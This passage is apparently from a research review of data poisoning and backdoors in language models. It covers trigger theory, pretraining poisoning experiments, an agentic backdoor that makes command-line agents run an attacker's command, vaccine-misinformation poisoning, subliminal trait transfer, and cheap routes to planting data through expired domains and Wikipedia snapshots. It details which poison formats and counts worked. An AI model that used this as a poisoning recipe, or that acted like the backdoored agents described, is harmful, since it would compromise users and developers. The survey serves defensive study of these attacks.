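where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. If the variance is the same in every direction, $d$ equals $D$, and if it all lies in one direction, $d$ is 1.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 95% of clean test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero. It was about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension.

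They found the same gap in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" had an effective dimension of more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A description made of random letters gave a similar result, and all the images sampled for either description looked like noise.

These are measurements, but the participation ratio of 3,060 mostly shows that the search hardly had to change the images it started from. Every sample begins as random noise, and a million images of pure noise would also have a participation ratio of about 3,060. Nearly every noise image is close to another that the network labels "cat" with great confidence. This is a striking fact about the network, but it concerns distance as much as dimension.

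The comparison also measures the human side indirectly, using photographs to stand in for what people would recognise. People can recognise cats in sketches and in photographs with added grain, so their "cat" region is certainly larger than the set of cat photographs, but it's hard to believe that it includes much random noise.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues work out a case that they can solve. They replace the "cat" region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the space of images, and ask how far another random point lies from it. In each coordinate, the difference between two random points has variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so the full difference counts there. In the other $d$ directions, the point lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond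 the ellipsoid's surface counts. If $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the expected squared distance is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2.$$

With $D = 3{,}072$, the expected squared distance between two random points is 512. The expected squared distance from a random point to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is almost as large, at about 509. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, with the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose to match the volume of the real network's region, the formula gives about 11. They report about 50, which presumably comes from their simulation, since the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

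This derivation is about randomly placed ellipsoids, and it doesn't fully explain the attack. It shows how high dimension can bring a class much closer, but not that the class comes within the attacker's limit. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves the input a squared distance of only 3. Finding out whether another class is that close requires looking at real networks.

Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from zero to more than 70%. More robust networks tended to have class regions of lower dimension, although none had been trained for low dimension. As predicted, the distance from a random image to a class region fell towards zero as the region's dimension rose. Distances from real photographs, which matter more to an attacker, were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Even the most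 robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of photographs. Images sampled from their class regions looked like recognisable animals only in a few classes with unusually low dimension, such as a deer class with a ratio of 80.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a network fully robust without closing this gap, but their test supports a correlation that could have other explanations. Training on adversarial examples, the dominant way to make a network robust, could shrink the class regions and improve robustness without one causing the other. The 90% threshold may also pick out a much more extreme set of images in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test images that they label correctly, so most real cat photographs fall outside their "cat" region, while most fall inside the region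 for an ordinary network, whose confidence is often above 95%.

Dimension also doesn't fully explain robustness. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its class regions had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. A more direct test would be to lower the dimension by some method other than training on adversarial examples and see whether robustness improved.

### Why clean data may not outweigh a trigger

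In poisoning, the input stays as it is and the parameters change. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training data is poisoned, the training loss is a weighted average:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

When an attacker tries to make a model worse at everything, or wrong about something that many documents cover, all the clean documents on the subject push the parameters in the opposite direction. The outcome therefore depends on $\rho$, the poisoned share.

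Suppose that $k$ planted pages recommend the wrong descaler for an espresso machine and $m$ honest pages recommend the right one in the same words. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong product. These pages contribute $-k \log q - m \log(1-q)$ to the loss, which is smallest at

$$q = \frac{k}{k+m}.$$

If the training set grows tenfold, $m$ grows tenfold too, and the planted pages lose most of their influence. But suppose that the attacker puts a string of characters that occurs nowhere else in front of the false advice. No honest page shows what should follow that string, so $m = 0$ and $q = 1$, however much clean data there is. With 250 planted pages, and one honest page on descaling per 100,000 documents, the figures are:

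| Clean documents | Honest pages on descaling | Wrong advice, no trigger | Wrong advice after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 2.4% | 100% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.25% | 100% |

So the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share when the attack uses a trigger. This argument would be exact for a lookup table that stored separate probabilities for every possible context. It is not a theorem about language models, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many contexts and never reaches the exact minimum of its loss.

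In real training, each planted document changes the parameters when the training software processes it, so 250 documents make the same number of changes in a small dataset as in a large one. But in the large dataset, more clean documents separate the planted ones, and training on them may gradually undo those changes. Developers also tend to adjust the learning rate and the number of documents per update when they train bigger models, which changes how much a single document affects the model.

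*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites an experimental result that fits the argument. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor in a pretrained model.

### What theorists have proved for simple models

In geometric terms, each training example is a point in space, the trigger is a shift in some direction, and a context that clean data never use is a direction in which they do not vary. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the clean examples in each class do not vary in the trigger's direction, a shift of any size can create a working backdoor, given enough data. A backdoor works in this sense if the model's error rates, with and without the trigger, shrink as fast as those of a clean model. If the clean data follow a bell curve in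 every direction, the attacker should choose the direction with the least variation, and the shift has to grow slowly with the size of the dataset. Image data often have many directions with almost no variation, which would explain why triggers that people can't see work so well.

The proof assumes that the share of poisoned examples stays fixed as the dataset grows, so it doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. Wang and colleagues left that question open.

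Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned example can be enough. Their attacker doesn't need to see the training data, but does need to know its size $n$, a limit $R$ on the length of any example, and details of the model and the training method. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example points in a random direction and must have a length greater than

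$$\frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ limits how closely any clean example lines up with the chosen direction and $C$ sets how heavily the training procedure penalises errors. In general, the required length grows in proportion to $n$. The attacker saves on the number of examples by making one of them enormous, and Peinemann and colleagues say plainly that they did not study whether a filter would notice it. But if the clean data have no component at all in the chosen direction, $\tau$ can be zero, and the required length is $1/\sqrt{C}$ for any size of dataset. In that case, they also prove that the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers as a clean one on clean data, so no test on clean data could reveal the attack.

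The result for neural networks requires more conditions, including a sufficiently wide network. In experiments on standard datasets, poisoned examples much smaller than the theory requires achieved a 100% attack success rate.

Making the trigger in the training data too strong can weaken the attack. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fixed the strength of the trigger used on the finished model and varied its strength in the training data. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose at first and then fell. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that their loss drops almost to zero, and they stop changing the parameters. Wang and colleagues found that stronger triggers always helped, but they used the same strength in training and in the attack. The two papers agree that a trigger works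 best in the direction where clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues explain that a classifier has little signal there to resist the trigger, and they saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, try to explain why a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor. They solve a model with a single artificial neuron that can respond to the square of a feature as well as to the feature. In a purely linear model, the required trigger strength grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$ when the poisoned share of the data, $\rho$, falls. If the neuron can adapt its feature to the trigger, the required strength grows only as $\rho^{-1/4}$. When the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the linear model but only 10 times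 as strong in the adaptive one. Accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to $\rho^2$, so a developer who tests for a drop in accuracy is unlikely to see one.

This makes small poisoned shares much easier to use, but it does not make the required number of poisoned examples constant. If the trigger's strength stays the same, both formulas give the same required share at every scale, so ten times as much clean data calls for ten times as many poisoned examples. This is because clean data in this model vary in every direction, including the trigger's, and so always counteract the poison to some extent. As variation in the trigger's direction shrinks, so does the required share. A direction that clean data leave unused therefore explains a constant number better than the shape of the neuron does.

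### How general damage grows

Poisoning can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how fast this damage grows with the poisoned share $\rho$. Standard theory predicts that the damage grows as $\rho^2$ when $\rho$ is small, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. This is because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to $\rho$, and the clean loss rises with the square of that distance. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, with clean loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and poisoned loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. The mixture is smallest at $\theta = \rho$, where the clean loss has risen by $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$.

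Halder and colleagues prove this for any smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, but their work began with training runs that did not follow this rule. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with different amounts of poison added. The poison consisted of chat exchanges in which a fixed trigger came before either random characters or French text. They compared each model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on clean text with that of an identical model trained without poison, but did not measure whether the trigger worked. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $C\rho^a$, but $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and stage of training.

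A non-integer power can't come from a smooth loss at its minimum. Halder and colleagues propose that it comes from *heavy-tailed* data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this signal, and one that lets them in also lets in more poison. Suppose that it ignores everything beyond a level $\tau$ (a cutoff, unrelated to the $\tau$ above), that the loss of signal shrinks as $\tau^{-\beta}$, and that the effect of the poison grows as $\rho\,\tau^{\gamma}$. The two errors balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\rho^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and the damage, which is the square of the error, then grows as

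$$\rho^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

When $\beta = \gamma$, the exponent is 1, so damage is proportional to the amount of poison. As the tail gets thinner, $\beta$ grows and the exponent returns to 2.

They also solve a regression model exactly and find two different exponents, depending on how much data there is for each parameter. When data are plentiful, each parameter receives a little poison, diluted by a lot of clean data. When data are scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but those that do have too few clean examples to outweigh it. For one typical tail, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so removing 99% of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of 100 when data are plentiful but only 10 when they are scarce. The smooth theory predicts a factor of 10,000, so a developer who filters out most of the poison could gain much less than that theory suggests.

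The idea that this regression result extends to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cutoff, because training has not yet reached the directions in which the loss is nearly flat. They found signs of a heavy tail in those directions in one model with 168 million parameters. They also must assume that their training runs lasted about as long as the theory requires for the effect to appear.

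There may also be a more mundane explanation. Training normally stops before the exact minimum, which adds a term proportional to $\rho$, and over a limited range the sum of a linear and a squared term can look like a power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues consider the linear term and argue that it can't account for their larger models. Their poison rates were higher than those in backdoor studies, and they list more runs at low rates as future work, which would help settle the question.

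### What these models leave out

Most of the theorems about triggers concern two-class classifiers that take lists of numbers as input, where an attacker can make the trigger as strong or weak as they like. When the trigger is a word in a document, an attacker can repeat it or choose a rarer one, but cannot make it a thousand times as large, as the attack with one poisoned example may require.

The mixture loss also treats poison as evenly spread through training. It accounts for the poisoned share of the data but not for timing, although a document that comes late, as in midtraining, is followed by a smaller amount of clean text to weaken its effect. The loss also leaves out post-training. Halder and colleagues stopped after pretraining, so we can't tell from their curves how much of the damage would remain in a finished assistant.

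The main gap in the theory of perturbations is text. The definition needs a measure of small changes, and swapping one token for another is not comparably small. Salvatore and colleagues expect that language models have an equivalent of the noise "cats", namely vast numbers of gibberish sequences that make a given next word likely, but they leave the measurement to others.

These results don't cover indirect prompt injection, in which the model may read the planted sentence correctly. The pretraining loss suggests why the model can treat that sentence as an order, since its formula has no term for who wrote each token. Developers can use post-training to teach a model to give text in a web page less authority than text from the user, but this training relies on examples, and the results above put no bound on how badly it might generalize to wording attackers haven't tried yet.

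## Training experiments with poisoned data

The theory doesn't establish how much poisoned data it takes to affect a real language model, or whether post-training removes the effect. To find out, researchers train models on data they have poisoned and test the results. Pretraining is expensive, so in most early experiments on large language models, researchers poisoned only the data used to fine-tune an already pretrained model. Since 2024, several teams have trained models from scratch on poisoned data.

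### Surviving post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data and then turned the models into chatbots using clean data. The models had 600 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. For post-training, the team used supervised fine-tuning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. The poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts. An outsider wouldn't know which markers a developer uses to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so the team used the markers of five other models.

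The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private text) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and promoted either one product over a rival or a falsehood, such as California being larger than Texas.

The gibberish attack worked best. After post-training, poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, and without the trigger their answers looked just like those of clean models. The prompt-repeating attack, the false beliefs and the product preferences also survived post-training. The harmful-request attack did not, and the models poisoned with it were about as safe as clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated response.

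Poisoning 0.1% of the training data meant poisoning 100 million tokens, as much text as several hundred novels. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but did not clearly work at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so these experiments can't show whether an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the data.

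### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained 72 models in total, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each of the eight combinations of model size and training set size.

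Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. This behavior does little harm, but researchers can measure it in a base model without post-training. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

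Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, so the attack still worked when their share was more than 20 times smaller.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, published graphs of how the backdoor developed. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began quite suddenly after the model had seen somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, whether the training set contained 250 or 500 of them. The runs with only 100 may have ended just short of the threshold.

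The larger models trained on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text are a better test because model size is fixed. In those runs, the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack worked, though the amount of text varied only fourfold.

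Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned examples, which trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, but also on how those examples were spread out. Training software updates the parameters after each *batch* of examples, and putting many poisoned examples in one batch made each of them less effective. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024 examples. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behavior. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one attack with thinly spread poison, and other attacks may need many more.

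For fine-tuning, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuning sets contained 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team fitted a formula for the attack success rate with $k$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could also fit their data. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, which took 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, made a bigger difference than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to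 20.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether later training removes a backdoor. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch to German. The team then imitated safety training by training models on German questions answered in English. A hundred such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples taught the opposite of what the backdoor did, much as safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers would not have such examples for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. The team did not post-train any of the 72 models from the gibberish experiments.

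### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They tried to make an agent that types commands to a computer run an attacker's command whenever it met a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, using the design of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. Post-training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that software could mark.

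The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A *demonstration* is a mock conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. A *declaration* is ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a page from a manual, that states that the trigger calls for the command. Another language model wrote roughly half a million declarations on 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

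They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of characters that does not appear in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to plant it where the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the company where several of the researchers work. A user at the target company might type such a path without the attacker's help.

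After post-training, the team gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and ran each request 32 times. This table gives averages over three training runs in which declarations made up 0.1% of the tokens. "Within 32 tries" means that at least one of the 32 answers to a request contained the attacker's command.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, single try | Ordinary trigger, within 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try | Rare trigger, within 32 tries |
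|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Demonstrations were far weaker. For the largest model, they achieved 3.2% within 32 tries with the ordinary trigger and 0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a habit the model learned from other conversations, but do not contradict something it learned as a fact. They did not test this explanation directly, but it would also help explain why the harmful-request attack by Zhang and colleagues failed, since that poison also consisted of transcripts.

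Post-training made the backdoor work more often. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate within 32 tries rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format for answering requests. The next two stages hardly changed the rate.

Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Clean models never produced the attacker's command. After post-training, the poisoned models did not produce it either on a standard set of 300 command-line requests.

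It's surprising that the rare trigger was weaker. By the lookup table argument, it should be stronger, because clean text never contains it. The test requests may explain much of the difference. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked the model to set up a machine or service, and some mentioned a remote setup script, so running an outside command was a natural response. For the rare trigger, the team used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. The team also doesn't report testing the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The models certainly learned the attacker's command from the poisoned data, but it's less clear how much the company's name influenced their use of it.

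The increase in attack success with model size is also less certain than the averages suggest. Extra data can't explain it, because all three sizes were trained on the same text, but success rates with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84% among the three 1.7-billion-parameter models. These models were also not capable agents, since the largest ones produced exactly the right command for only about 12% of the standard requests. The tests checked for the attacker's command in a single answer instead of letting the agent work through a long task.

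### Documents, tokens and shares

Both studies include runs with 250 poisoned documents, but the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while those that Hu and colleagues used averaged about 200. It makes more sense to compare tokens:

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Training set (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 100 | 168,000 | 6–260 billion | No working backdoor |
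| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 6–260 billion | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | – | 1 million | 100 billion | Worked after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, attacker's command, either trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 15–100 billion | No successes |
| Hu and colleagues, attacker's command, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 100 billion | 1.4% within 32 tries |
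| Hu and colleagues, attacker's command, rare trigger | 500,000 | 100 million | 100 billion | 10.5% within 32 tries |

The gibberish results agree well, with Souly and colleagues finding a threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens and Zhang and colleagues finding one between roughly 100,000 and a million. Hu and colleagues' attack barely worked with about half a million tokens. On one model with 4 billion parameters, its success rate was 1.4% with 32 tries per request and 0.07% with a single try.

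Similar amounts of poison reliably produced gibberish in one study but almost never produced the attacker's command in the other. The command is harder to learn because the model has to reproduce one exact string in the middle of an unrelated task, whereas any nonsense counts as gibberish. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, and their documents were much shorter. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

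The studies also differ in what they show about whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues provide evidence that the number matters more, at least for simple behaviours. Hu and colleagues' main runs can't settle the question for agents, because in a training set of fixed size the two rise and fall together. In a few extra runs that come closer to settling it, they put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into training sets of three sizes, each matched to a model. The attack succeeded within 32 tries on 0.6% of requests for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These figures should be about equal if only the number mattered, and should fall steadily if only the share did. The results fit neither pattern, but each figure comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs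 were large throughout the study.

It's unclear whether the count of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data matters, and the answer affects how hard an attack would be. Suppose an attacker needs 100 million tokens of declarations for a training set of 100 billion. If only the count matters, the attacker would still need 100 million tokens, or half a million short documents, for the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3. If the share matters, the attacker would need 5.9 billion tokens, or about 30 million documents. Half a million pages would be a big spam campaign, but 30 million would be hard for anyone to publish unnoticed. Developers shouldn't rely on attackers needing the larger number, since the best evidence on dilution, from the gibberish runs, suggests the smaller one would be enough.

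According to Anthropic, though, an attacker's main difficulty may be getting any page into a training set, rather than getting in enough of them. It adds that someone who could guarantee a place for one page could just make that page longer.

### False medical claims

Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, tested false medical claims of the kind anyone could post online. In the main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Another language model wrote the 2,000 poisoned articles for five dollars in total.

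The gibberish attack survived post-training at the same share, 0.001%, but the false vaccine articles had a much smaller effect. This fits the theory that honest documents dilute a false claim but not a secret trigger. If the number of honest articles about vaccines grows in proportion to the training set, an attacker would need 40,000 false articles in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens for the same effect, and they would cost $100 at the price the team paid.

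A small increase still matters in medicine because a patient can receive a harmful answer without knowing a trigger. The poisoned models performed as well as before on standard language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models also did not detect the poisoning.

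### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it, an effect called *subliminal learning*. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. Students trained this way often named the teacher's favourite animal as their own. The researchers also passed on *misalignment*, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, and used computer code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers.

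van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 lists and compared it with a control student, whose lists came from a model without the preference. The largest effect they describe was in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. When the teacher's favourite politician was Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

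A reviewer would have found nothing suspicious in the lists. The team trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

However, the effect is inconsistent. Student models whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did. The effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral.

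Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace much of this to the method of fine-tuning. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to save memory. It leaves a model's original parameters fixed and adds a small trainable correction. For a table of parameters $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $\tilde d$ columns, the new table is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde d$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The *rank* $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. A preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, while eagles, owls and wolves did best at rank 64. Very low and very high ranks worked badly, and when the team trained all the parameters in the ordinary way, the effect disappeared.

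The effect also depended on the student having the same system prompt in training and in the test. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Most of the effect came from the correction at a single word in that prompt, the name "Qwen". The prompt therefore worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had intended it to.

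Calling the effect an "artifact" understates its importance, because many developers use LoRA. But the finding weakens the case that subliminal learning happens in all kinds of training. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 throughout, so their replication doesn't rebut the finding. Ministral might have picked up some of the preferences at another rank. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works and no longer offers it for those models, so outsiders can't check whether those results depended on LoRA.

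Subliminal learning would be difficult to use as an attack. In these replications, the student started as a copy of the teacher's model, and every example in its fine-tuning set came from the teacher. An attacker would have to know which model the victim planned to fine-tune and supply much of the data, and these tests don't show how much clean data would cancel the effect. A developer is more likely to pass on an unnoticed flaw by accident, by training a model on the output of an earlier version. Testing the new model for one known flaw may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait in the teacher can also strengthen different traits in the student.

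### From the laboratory to a developer's training run

Commercial models train on far more text than the models in these experiments. Olmo 3's pretraining set was about 23 times as large as the largest in Souly and colleagues' study and 59 times as large as the one in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they base this on three small model sizes with widely varying results. Anthropic considers it unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would be enough to compromise larger models or to produce more harmful behaviours.

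The researchers also put their poisoned data directly into the training set. A real attacker's pages would first have to pass a developer's filters, which are often secret, and measuring how many would pass requires a different kind of study. None of the pretraining experiments included midtraining, which might weaken a backdoor, or strengthen it if the midtraining data contained some of the poison.

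When researchers poison a model themselves and the attack succeeds, the result shows only that the method can work under the conditions of the experiment. Matsuoka (2026) stresses in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that such a result is not evidence that any released model contains a backdoor.

An attacker would know much less about those conditions than the researchers did. Hu and colleagues could compare declarations with demonstrations and find that one worked and the other mostly failed. An outsider could run small-scale tests, since pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which a well-funded group could rent. But they couldn't test with the target's own data, filters and post-training, so they might publish the poison, wait months for a new model and find that the trigger did nothing. A failed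 experiment also gives a developer little reassurance, because someone may yet find a better way to write the poison. With the ordinary trigger, changing how the poison was written raised the success rate from 3.2% to 92.7%.

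## Measurements of whether planted text reaches training sets

Several teams have measured how often an outsider's text would get into a training set through the processes that developers use to collect data.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks that exploit the delay between someone publishing data and a developer downloading it.

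Many large image datasets, such as LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different picture under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues checked the prices of expired domains and found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had lapsed during the nearly a year it took to collect.

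The team bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these lists. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also poisoned a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A new model trained on that copy mislabeled a chosen picture 60% of the time.

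The other attack uses Wikipedia. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia releases twice a month. The copying software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. A bad edit made just before then stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get such edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, but they didn't test this by making any edits. The estimate also ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would probably manage less.

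After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets published a cryptographic hash of every image, and the team added an option to the most popular download program to reject images that don't match. This check also rejects images that websites have only resized or recompressed, which happens often. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had time to clean it. The Wikimedia researchers they contacted acknowledged the weakness.

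Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data. They found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was using it to show advertisements.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's training data. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, where an attacker can't know in advance which pages the crawler will copy or which ones will pass the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

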